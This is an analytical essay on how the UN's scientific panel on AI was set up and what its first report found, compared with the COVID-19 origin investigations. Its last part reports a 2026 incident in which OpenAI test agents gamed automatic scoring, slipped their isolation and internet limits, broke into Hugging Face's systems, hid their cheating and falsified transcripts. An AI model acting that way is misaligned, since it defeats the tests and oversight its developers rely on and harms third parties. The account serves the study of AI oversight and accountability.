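In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to the UN Panel's FAQ page, the body finished its work in 2024 by proposing a scientific panel and a worldwide dialogue on AI governance. Governments committed to both that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and then took most of a year to negotiate the details.

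General Assembly resolution 79/325, of 26 August 2025, created a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, using existing research, and may publish shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. Like the IPCC's authors, they do not prescribe policy. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that has no power to make rules.

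The resolution keeps both bodies out of military matters, so the UN Panel does not cover autonomous weapons or chemical and biological misuse involving armed forces. This probably made agreement easier, because the leading AI countries are also military rivals. But military and civilian uses are hard to separate, since a system that finds flaws in civilian software can help an army as well as a criminal.

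No government asked for a vote on the AI resolution, although the United States could have. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025), the American delegation asked for a vote that same morning on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was alone in opposing that text.

### The argument over independence

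The negotiators argued most about whether governments should have any influence over the UN Panel. Oweke, who represented the developing countries, writes that these countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any such link.

A country with few AI researchers and no large AI company has little influence over the science except through its government, which helps explain why developing countries wanted the link. Richer countries could point to the IPCC, where government delegates bargain over wording and have recently held up the timetable.

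The richer countries largely won. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the European Union's speaker stressed the UN Panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" and warned others not to take this as a retreat from their priorities. Their main priority was capacity-building, or helping poorer countries to develop, test and govern AI themselves.

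Limiting technology companies' involvement was much less contentious. Industry pays for a large share of AI research, and Oweke argues that this skews the field towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a response to an early draft of the resolution, recommended putting companies in a separate advisory council and allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

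Governments were also wary of the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates. Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide the secretariat and preferred to draw on agencies across the UN system. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies.

Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution. The IPCC's member states decide how authors prepare reports, resolve disputes and declare conflicts of interest, whereas the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out these procedures themselves.

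### The appointment vote

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Guterres recommended 21 men and 19 women from 37 countries, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American delegate cited sovereignty and called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The UN Panel, which includes two Americans despite the US objection, had not yet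 published anything, so the objection cannot have been to its science.

China asked the UN Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Ukraine supported the UN Panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Governments voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without withholding support from the rest.

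Guterres said the UN Panel would let all countries, whatever their technological capacity, "engage on an equal footing" (Euronews, 2026). This aim is more realistic for most UN members than for the United States or China, which have plenty of their own AI experts.

### What the preliminary report found

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel was due to present its first annual report in July. On 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, it published a more modest *Preliminary Report*. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript of the launch.

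The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months and has risen considerably since. Safety tests have not improved as fast. AI companies largely design the tests of their own systems, and government experts mostly see only the results that companies choose to share. The members conclude that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, whereas independent bodies assess medicines and aircraft.

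They also found that very few companies and countries control AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries have 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models. The members write that a country that relies on foreign models may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

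Much of the report covers subjects that the Safety Report largely leaves out, such as health, schools, languages and children. The members found that AI tends to help where the support it depends on is already in place. In India it has screened more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and saved many from going blind because a network of clinics could treat them afterwards. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, but worse when tested later. A tutoring system that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results.

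AI performs poorly in most languages. There are more than 7,000, and developers train and optimise AI for only a small fraction of them. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English.

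Some of the panel's inferences are weaker than the facts behind them. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel's members take this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. They may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so some of the difference may come from which workers the researchers studied.

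The haste shows in places. The summary compares jobs in 2018 with jobs in 1945 without naming a country, while the main text gives the earlier year as 1940 and the country as the United States. The IPCC's reviewers would probably have caught the discrepancies.

### What science cannot yet answer

The members list seven examples of questions they cannot answer confidently. Two of these are whether gains on particular tasks will add up to growth across an economy and what will happen to jobs overall. Forecasts of AI's economic effect range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply.

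They found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use biological or chemical weapons, but nobody understands well how large the danger is or under what conditions it could lead to an intentional pandemic. They also lack good evidence on AI's use of energy and water, its supply chain from mines to discarded hardware, and its long-term effects on people and societies.

The panel's members counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary promises by companies, and found little evidence of how well any of them works. A government that accepted the rest of the report would still not know which measures to adopt. Cooper saw the same obstacle in the cholera conferences.

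Loss of control is not on the list, although it divides AI researchers more than almost any other subject. The members write that the risk grows significantly as systems gain independence and that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI. They do not estimate how likely such a loss is and, unlike the Safety Report, do not describe the researchers who think it implausible.

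### "Broad consensus"

The UN Panel's task includes recording where scientists disagree. Its report does this for some outside research, such as the economic forecasts, but doesn't show where the Panel's own members disagreed. A disclaimer describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Readers can't tell whether all 40 members supported a given sentence or only 25 did.

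Ressa described the process differently at the launch. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre and demand the most evidence for the most contested claims. The result, she said, was the minimum they all agreed on. If so, the report has the same bias towards caution that researchers found in the IPCC. But the report also carries a disclaimer that some members may reject some of its points, which would be unnecessary if all 40 had accepted the text.

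A minister who read only the report would think it forecast accelerating AI progress. Bengio told the same reporters that progress might stop next month, continue at its present rapid pace or accelerate as AI improves itself, and that he had no way of knowing which. The report mentions shortages of energy and data, but its list of possible long-term developments starts with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration" and includes no scenario in which progress stalls.

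In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that 40 experts from many disciplines and regions ought to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it can show where they do. They want the panel to publish the competing views, its method of reaching conclusions, and standard terms for degrees of confidence. The United Kingdom had asked for much the same in February. The panel could hardly have done all this in a preliminary report written in six weeks, but it could have marked a few disputed passages with little extra work.

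### How it compares with the IPCC and the Safety Report

The three bodies give governments very different roles.

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| What governments do | Set the outline, nominate authors, approve the summary line by line | Nominate experts who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
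| Final say over the text | Governments and authors together, for the summary | Chair and writers | Members |
| Outside review | Two rounds open to any expert | Specialists, companies, civil society and government nominees | None described in the first report |
| Time between reports | Six to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with thematic briefs |

Governments chose the UN Panel's authors but have no control over what it writes. This gives it more legitimacy than the Safety Report without the bargaining that slows the IPCC. But as with the Safety Report, any government can dispute a finding later.

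Bengio defended the arrangement at the launch. He said that facts and preferences are different, that mixing them distorts the truth, and that people who had watched the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised keeping them separate. When a reporter asked why the UN Panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before release, he answered that recommendations were not its job. Ressa added that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because the Panel had refrained from making them.

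The report does not always keep to this separation. Its members say the "most urgent" change required is a shift from moderating online content to regulating the design of the systems behind it. They also suggest that a Global Fund on AI, proposed by Guterres, may help poorer countries, and that a UN-based platform is a promising place for talks between developers, governments and scientists. These may all be good ideas, but a government that accuses the UN of overreach will notice that a UN body sees merit in expanding the UN's role.

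The UN Panel and the Safety Report are also more closely connected than the table shows. Bengio is involved in both, and the UN Panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including for its account of what companies know that governments do not.

### Funders, employers and conflicts of interest

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain paid for the UN Panel's work together with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues note that the report names these donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of the members' interests. They say this is not evidence of undue influence, but object that outsiders have no way to check for it.

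Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could cause a conflict, according to the UN Panel's FAQ page, and they promise not to take instructions from any government. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether to publish these disclosures. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer publication for AI because a few companies hold so much power and money. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists members' posts, but a biography rarely includes shares, grants or consulting fees.

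They also asked whether governments can filter the findings. The FAQ page partly answers this by stating that the UN neither reviews nor approves them. The critics have ties too. Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the UN Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both ties at the end, and its authors want roughly this kind of disclosure from the UN Panel.

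In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published by the investigative outlet Byline Times, made the more serious charge that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose products the panel assesses. By the outlet's account, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This could mean that members declared their ties and stood aside from some decisions, or that nobody managed the problem. The acknowledgement does not show that a funder changed a finding, but published declarations would have let readers judge this for themselves months earlier.

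The four members who work for large technology firms raise a similar problem. They probably know things about advanced systems that no academic does, and they cannot outvote the other 36 members. But Oweke notes that employees of some of these firms have accused their employers of suppressing unfavourable research, and a member who works for such a firm may find it hard to press a point against it.

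The report's dependence on companies' evidence may matter more than who employs the panel's members. It warns that developers test their own products, but relies on developers for some of its most striking facts. Its account of Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely respected operating system, draws mainly on Anthropic. The figures showing that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 20 or 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 come from Mozilla, the browser's maker. Tucker and colleagues also object to the estimate of how fast AI agents' tasks are lengthening, but this is a weaker example because the measurements come from METR, which is not a developer.

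Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN's digital office and coordinates the secretariat, said in a UN press release that the facts were now "independently verified". That overstates what the panel did, because its members assessed published research but did not repeat the companies' tests.

### Critics who want more on corporate power

Bradley McNeil, who studies AI governance at McMaster University, thinks the UN Panel identifies the problem of concentrated power but supports policies that would make it worse. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that spreading AI quickly to poorer countries requires investment from the companies that already dominate it. A country can build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The proposed global fund would not solve this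 if technology companies supplied much of its money and computing power.

The obvious reply is that the UN Panel has no mandate to recommend breaking up companies or redistributing their resources. That reply is weaker because the members wrote favourably about private investment and the fund. But they also mention alternatives, such as coalitions of countries that pool money and talent, and models with downloadable weights, whose makers cannot withdraw access. McNeil accepts that the report examines the economics of AI more directly than earlier UN documents did.

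In a related criticism, Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) objects that the report's definition of AI as systems that perceive, learn and act directs attention to the machine and away from the people who decide what it does. The article attributes this to Bengio's concern with existential risk, and adds that dire warnings about a product's power can serve as free advertising for its maker. The definition does leave people out, but elsewhere the members stress developers' choices, for instance by calling AI's power to persuade "engineered, not inevitable".

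Tucker and colleagues complain that the report puts advanced AI and catastrophe first and gives less room to the harms of existing systems. This is true of its central warning but less true of the whole report, which covers sexual images of children, deaths linked to chatbots, surveillance and discrimination at length. Their better criticism is that the members never explain how they chose and ranked their topics. The UN Panel had planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, but the first one it published, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), was about AI agents breaking into a company's systems.

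### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

When Guterres launched the report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026), and told governments not to wait. The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later, on 6 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international meeting on AI to bring all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and civil society.

In more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected over six months before the meeting, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they are not a poll. Still, the split fits what China and the developing countries had said in the General Assembly, and it weakens the hope that a shared assessment will produce joint action against AI's dangers. The students in Magdeburg all stood to lose the same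 €15, whereas many governments apparently worry less about a catastrophe than about being left without the technology.

The two aims overlap more than the ranking suggests. A country that cannot test a model in its own languages cannot tell whether the model is safe there. The UN Panel lists national safety institutes among the ways to build capacity. Training testers in poorer countries would serve both groups, although it would do little to restrain the companies with the most advanced systems.

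At the meeting, Guterres proposed a pledge on children's safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the resolution had excluded from the Dialogue's scope. The European Union said a credible, independent scientific baseline was needed. The United States, which had called the forum an overreach, took part at a lower level, sending an adviser from the White House science office who emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty.

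The specialists who met later that month under a rule of anonymity had mixed views. Some were encouraged that the report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security. More than one saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to shape how the world governs AI. Others found the talks abstract. Delegates had had less than a week to read the report, so it is too early to expect much evidence of its influence.

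The Dialogue may not last long enough to provide it. Its only other planned session is in New York in May 2027, when the UN Panel will present its next annual report. The Panel members' terms run until February 2029, so unless governments extend the Dialogue, the Panel will then no longer have the meeting it was meant to inform.

The two leading AI powers are also building groups of their own. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth at a summit in Washington. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and hopes to host in Shanghai. Both efforts are mainly about developing AI and sharing its benefits, and the countries involved signed without waiting for the UN Panel's findings.

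## Investigations of disputed events: the origin of COVID-19 and the 2026 AI breach

Most scientific assessments rely on published research, which anyone can read. Investigators of a single event also need samples, records or logs, and the people who hold them may be at fault. When the WHO looked for the origin of COVID-19, the Chinese government held most of the evidence. In September 2026 the UN Panel published its first thematic brief, about a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face. OpenAI, which had been testing the agents, held the models and most of the logs.

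### The joint study of 2021

In May 2020 the WHO's member states asked it to identify the "zoonotic source" of the new virus, meaning the animal it came from (WHO, 2021). Their request did not mention laboratories. The WHO needed China's consent to investigate there, so the two agreed on a joint study. Seventeen Chinese and 17 international experts took part between 14 January and 10 February 2021, more than a year after the first known cases. The international experts spent the first two weeks in quarantine.

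Chinese scientists had already done most of the research, and the visitors mainly reviewed the results. They learned of 174 people in Wuhan who had fallen ill in December 2019. Of those with a known history, about a third had a link to the Huanan seafood market, which also sold live wild animals, and 45% had no link to any market. Chinese doctors had searched about 76,000 medical files for earlier cases, but they used an early definition of the disease that would have missed mild cases. The joint team therefore recommended a new search.

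The team also visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, but did not audit it. According to Devex's *Wuhan COVID-19 virus lab leak 'extremely unlikely'*, Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, told reporters that no laboratory had the virus or a close relative, and that the team thought the virus was very unlikely to have escaped from the institute. A *New York Times* reporter, cited in China Digital Times' *World Health Organization’s Coronavirus Investigation Report Meets Widespread Condemnation*, wrote that the team had simply accepted the institute's assurances.

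CGTN's *WHO releases report on COVID-19 origin-tracing joint study with China* (2021) gives the joint team's ratings of four possible routes: infection through an intermediate animal was "likely to very likely", direct infection from the original animal host "possible-to-likely", imported frozen food "possible", and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". Chinese officials favoured the frozen food route, which would put the origin outside China. One reason for the laboratory rating, quoted in China Daily's *WHO* (2021), was that there was "no record" of closely related viruses in any laboratory before December 2019, but the team had not been able to inspect the records, which weakens this evidence.

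### Fourteen governments object

Before the WHO-China report came out, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke of "real concerns about the methodology and the process" (Axios, *Long-awaited WHO-China report inconclusive on coronavirus origins*, 2021). After its publication on 30 March 2021, 14 governments objected in a joint statement that the study had been badly delayed and "lacked access to complete, original data and samples" (Fortune, 2021).

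The signatories, listed in the UK government's *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*, included Australia, Britain, Denmark, Japan and the United States, which all had scientists on the team. A scientist's participation evidently does not commit their government to the findings.

Tedros, whose organisation had convened the study, was almost as critical. *COVID-19 origins report inconclusive* (UN News, 2021) reports that he told governments the assessment was not extensive enough. He said the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation and offered to send specialists. That July the Chinese government rejected a second phase that would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

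Tedros then set up SAGO, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. According to the WHO (2025), its job was to design a general method for investigating new pathogens and to apply it to COVID-19. Its 27 members served in a personal capacity, and the group met 52 times. It published its main findings on 27 June 2025 in the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025).

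### The evidence for the market

SAGO's members considered swabs from the Huanan market the most compelling evidence for an animal origin. Chinese scientists took the swabs from stalls after the authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020. Some of the stalls where they found the virus also contained genetic material from wild mammals that can catch it, such as raccoon dogs. These animals had therefore been at the same stalls as the virus, although an infected stallholder could also have left it there.

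Early patients clustered around the market, including many with no known connection to it. Doctors may have looked harder for cases nearby, which would exaggerate the pattern. Analyses of early genomes suggest that the virus entered the human population twice, which a group of infected animals would explain more easily than a single laboratory accident. Chinese researchers tested 43,850 blood samples that donors in Wuhan had given before the outbreak and found no antibodies to the virus, so it probably wasn't circulating widely before December. Animals have passed coronaviruses to people before, as civets did with SARS and camels with MERS.

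However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market. Many animals were probably gone before anyone could sample them, and China has published no results from the farms that supplied them. The closest known bat virus, from Laos, shares 96.8% of its genome with the COVID-19 virus. That leaves more than 900 differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters, too many for the bat virus to be the direct parent. The first infections may also have happened elsewhere, and the market may only have spread the virus further.

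### The evidence for a laboratory accident

The case for an accident is mostly circumstantial. The pandemic began in a city where scientists collected and studied bat coronaviruses. The virus has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human cells, and researchers elsewhere had inserted such sites into other coronaviruses. US officials have claimed that several people at the Wuhan institute fell ill in the autumn of 2019, and that some of its researchers probably did not take adequate precautions.

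However, furin cleavage sites occur naturally in other coronaviruses, and nobody has shown that any laboratory had the virus, or its immediate ancestor, before the outbreak. In 2023 the US intelligence agencies reported finding no direct evidence of an accident at a Wuhan laboratory, but they still disagreed about the origin. The National Intelligence Council and four agencies leaned towards infection from an animal, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory accident. The CIA was undecided then, but in January 2025 it said, with low confidence, that an accident was more likely.

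Independent investigators were not free to look for direct evidence of an accident, so its absence is weaker evidence against one than it would otherwise be. It is consistent with either no accident or one that the authorities concealed.

### What SAGO concluded and what it could not see

| Explanation | Joint study, 2021 | SAGO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Infection from animals | From "possible" to "very likely", depending on the route | Best supported by the available evidence |
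| Imported frozen food | Possible | No new evidence for it |
| Laboratory accident | Extremely unlikely | Impossible to assess without more data |
| Deliberate modification in a laboratory, then an accident | Not rated | Not supported by the evidence |

SAGO's view of an animal origin is close to the joint team's, and most virus experts in the 2024 survey shared it. SAGO and the joint team differed on the possibility of a laboratory accident. SAGO had no new evidence that one had occurred, but its members thought they could neither confirm it nor rule it out without the records. The joint team had mistakenly treated missing evidence as evidence against an accident.

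SAGO's members had no original raw data from any source. The WHO asked China for more than 500 genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan and where they came from, and information on laboratory work, safety and staff health. China supplied none of this and proposed instead that investigators look at laboratories in other countries.

The WHO also asked the United States for the data behind its intelligence assessments and did not get them, while Germany replied that it was still preparing its report. Intelligence agencies often have good reason to protect their sources, but without the data SAGO had to treat their conclusions as opinions. Its members noted that politics might have influenced some of the government reports.

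Four of the 27 members are not listed as authors. The members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked for their names to be left off, and Carlos Morel resigned two weeks before publication. A Cuban member signed the report but objected in a footnote to evaluating the possibility of a laboratory accident at all. Readers can therefore see who dissented, which they can't do with the UN Panel's preliminary report on AI.

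By then the two governments most involved had announced their own answers. In a white paper published in April 2025, the Chinese government declared the search in China complete and blamed imported frozen goods. The same month, the White House put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin.

SAGO's report satisfied few people outside government either. Inter Press Service (2025) quoted a complaint that the report added "almost nothing" to earlier work by independent investigators. Others worried that the laboratory hypothesis was being taken too seriously. The University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), which republishes an article by experts, blames "false balance" in news coverage for encouraging conspiracy theories.

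The origin of COVID-19 is still an open question. In February 2026, 23 of SAGO's original members summarised their work in the *Nature* article *COVID's origins* and again concluded that most of the published evidence favoured an animal origin.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The AI breach began with an OpenAI test of how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible problems. Many agents looked for ways to cheat, and no human directed the individual steps they took. They communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They also got past limits on their internet access and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

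METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been learning how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and others on an internal prototype. None had the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

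OpenAI did not notice for about a week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main activity begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer |
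| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |

Nobody disputes who carried out the AI breach, whereas the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and published them four weeks before OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have denied that the attack took place. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own systems. To find out why they did it, investigators needed records that only OpenAI had.

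### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders some of those records. It hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, and invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, along with most of the messages the agents had exchanged. WHO investigators never got anything comparable from the laboratories in Wuhan.

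OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It restricted investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although related activity had begun in May. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, citing intellectual property. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

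Some of the difficulties were unrelated to secrecy. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsifications by the agents under investigation, though all those it found were minor.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the work. It also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and had worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The WHO, which also needed an invitation to investigate, had praised China in January 2020 for a similar reason.

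OpenAI's own report was less open in one important respect. Forlini notes that it did not include the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Without those instructions, it is harder to judge how much of the behaviour came from the models and how much from the way people set up the test.

### What the UN Panel concluded

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. It released the text before final editing so that leaders arriving for the General Assembly could read it. The Panel says it drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. It does not report examining the models or logs itself, so its only evidence about the breach beyond the companies' disclosures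 came through METR, on OpenAI's terms.

The members concluded that conditions much like those in the Safety Report had occurred together outside a laboratory: the agents had goals that conflicted with what people wanted, and the ability and opportunity to pursue them. They warned that more capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, so stopping this attack does not guarantee that the next one will be stopped. They also found that failures can spread between companies and countries, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

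The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It makes no recommendations, though it describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems. It also mentions experts who consider human extinction from AI highly unlikely, which is an improvement on the preliminary report.

The breach was arguably a loss of control under the broad definition used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, since hundreds of agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI's knowledge. It does not meet the stricter definition in the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio leads both the panel and the report, so he is well placed to establish a single definition for both.

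Governments said little specific about the brief. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after publication. In *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, relayed the findings without comment, including the suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Unlike in the COVID-19 investigation, the Chinese government had no evidence of its own at stake.

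### A failure of machines or of management

Critics accepted the basic facts but thought the UN Panel had drawn the wrong lesson. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the breach was a familiar failure of security and oversight, because agents with a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it will predictably take harmful shortcuts. They thought the UN Panel's focus on the agents' aims drew attention away from the people who had built and tested the agents.

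Tucker and colleagues also objected to the UN Panel's language. The Panel's members say that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and don't imply a humanlike mind, but they also write that some agents, for the good of the group, "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. Tucker and colleagues argue that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text and should not be read as evidence of intentions.

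The critics' argument about responsibility is strong. A court can ask why OpenAI failed to notice an attack for a week without knowing whether an agent has intentions. The UN Panel's members discuss legal liability but say it is hard to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one company. In their press release, they say that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked" but not by whom, which rather supports the critics.

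The critics are less convincing when they write that the system did exactly what its makers had built it to do. OpenAI wanted agents that solved problems, but its agents attacked another company and tried to hide their cheating. The cause matters for prevention, whatever one thinks about machine minds. Stronger barriers should solve the problem if weak ones were the only cause, but they may fail too if training also produces agents that look for ways around them. The two explanations are compatible, and the UN Panel accepts both.

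### Evidence held by states and companies

Independent checking settled much less in these two cases than it had in January 2020, when laboratories around the world could confirm the virus's genome themselves. The genome identified the virus but could not show how the first person caught it. Any surviving records that might show this, such as those on market animals and laboratory staff, are in one country.

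A company's evidence about an AI model can be even harder to check. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its internal prototype, and outsiders who read its transcripts can't easily tell whether others are missing. In principle, though, logs last longer than evidence from a live market. The Huanan market's animals were gone within days, but OpenAI could still search its records weeks later and bring METR back twice to fill gaps.

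One government and one company are too few to show that companies are generally more open than governments. OpenAI admitted its role only after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and might have said less if nobody else had known. South Africa, by contrast, announced the omicron variant within days and suffered for it. Full access might not have ended either dispute. Tucker and colleagues disagree with the UN Panel mainly about what the evidence means, and some governments might have gone on blaming each other for COVID-19 whatever the Wuhan laboratories' records contained. But the two cases show that assessors cannot make up for missing records by being eminent, numerous or independent.

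Companies can also have a defensible reason for withholding evidence. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

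That reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it may also be sound, because in the race models news of a rival's progress can make laboratories cut corners. Confidential access is a reasonable compromise, since at least someone outside the company sees the evidence, but it works only for governments that trust whoever saw it. A Chinese official who doubts METR's estimate cannot check it, just as an American official could not check what the joint team heard in Wuhan.
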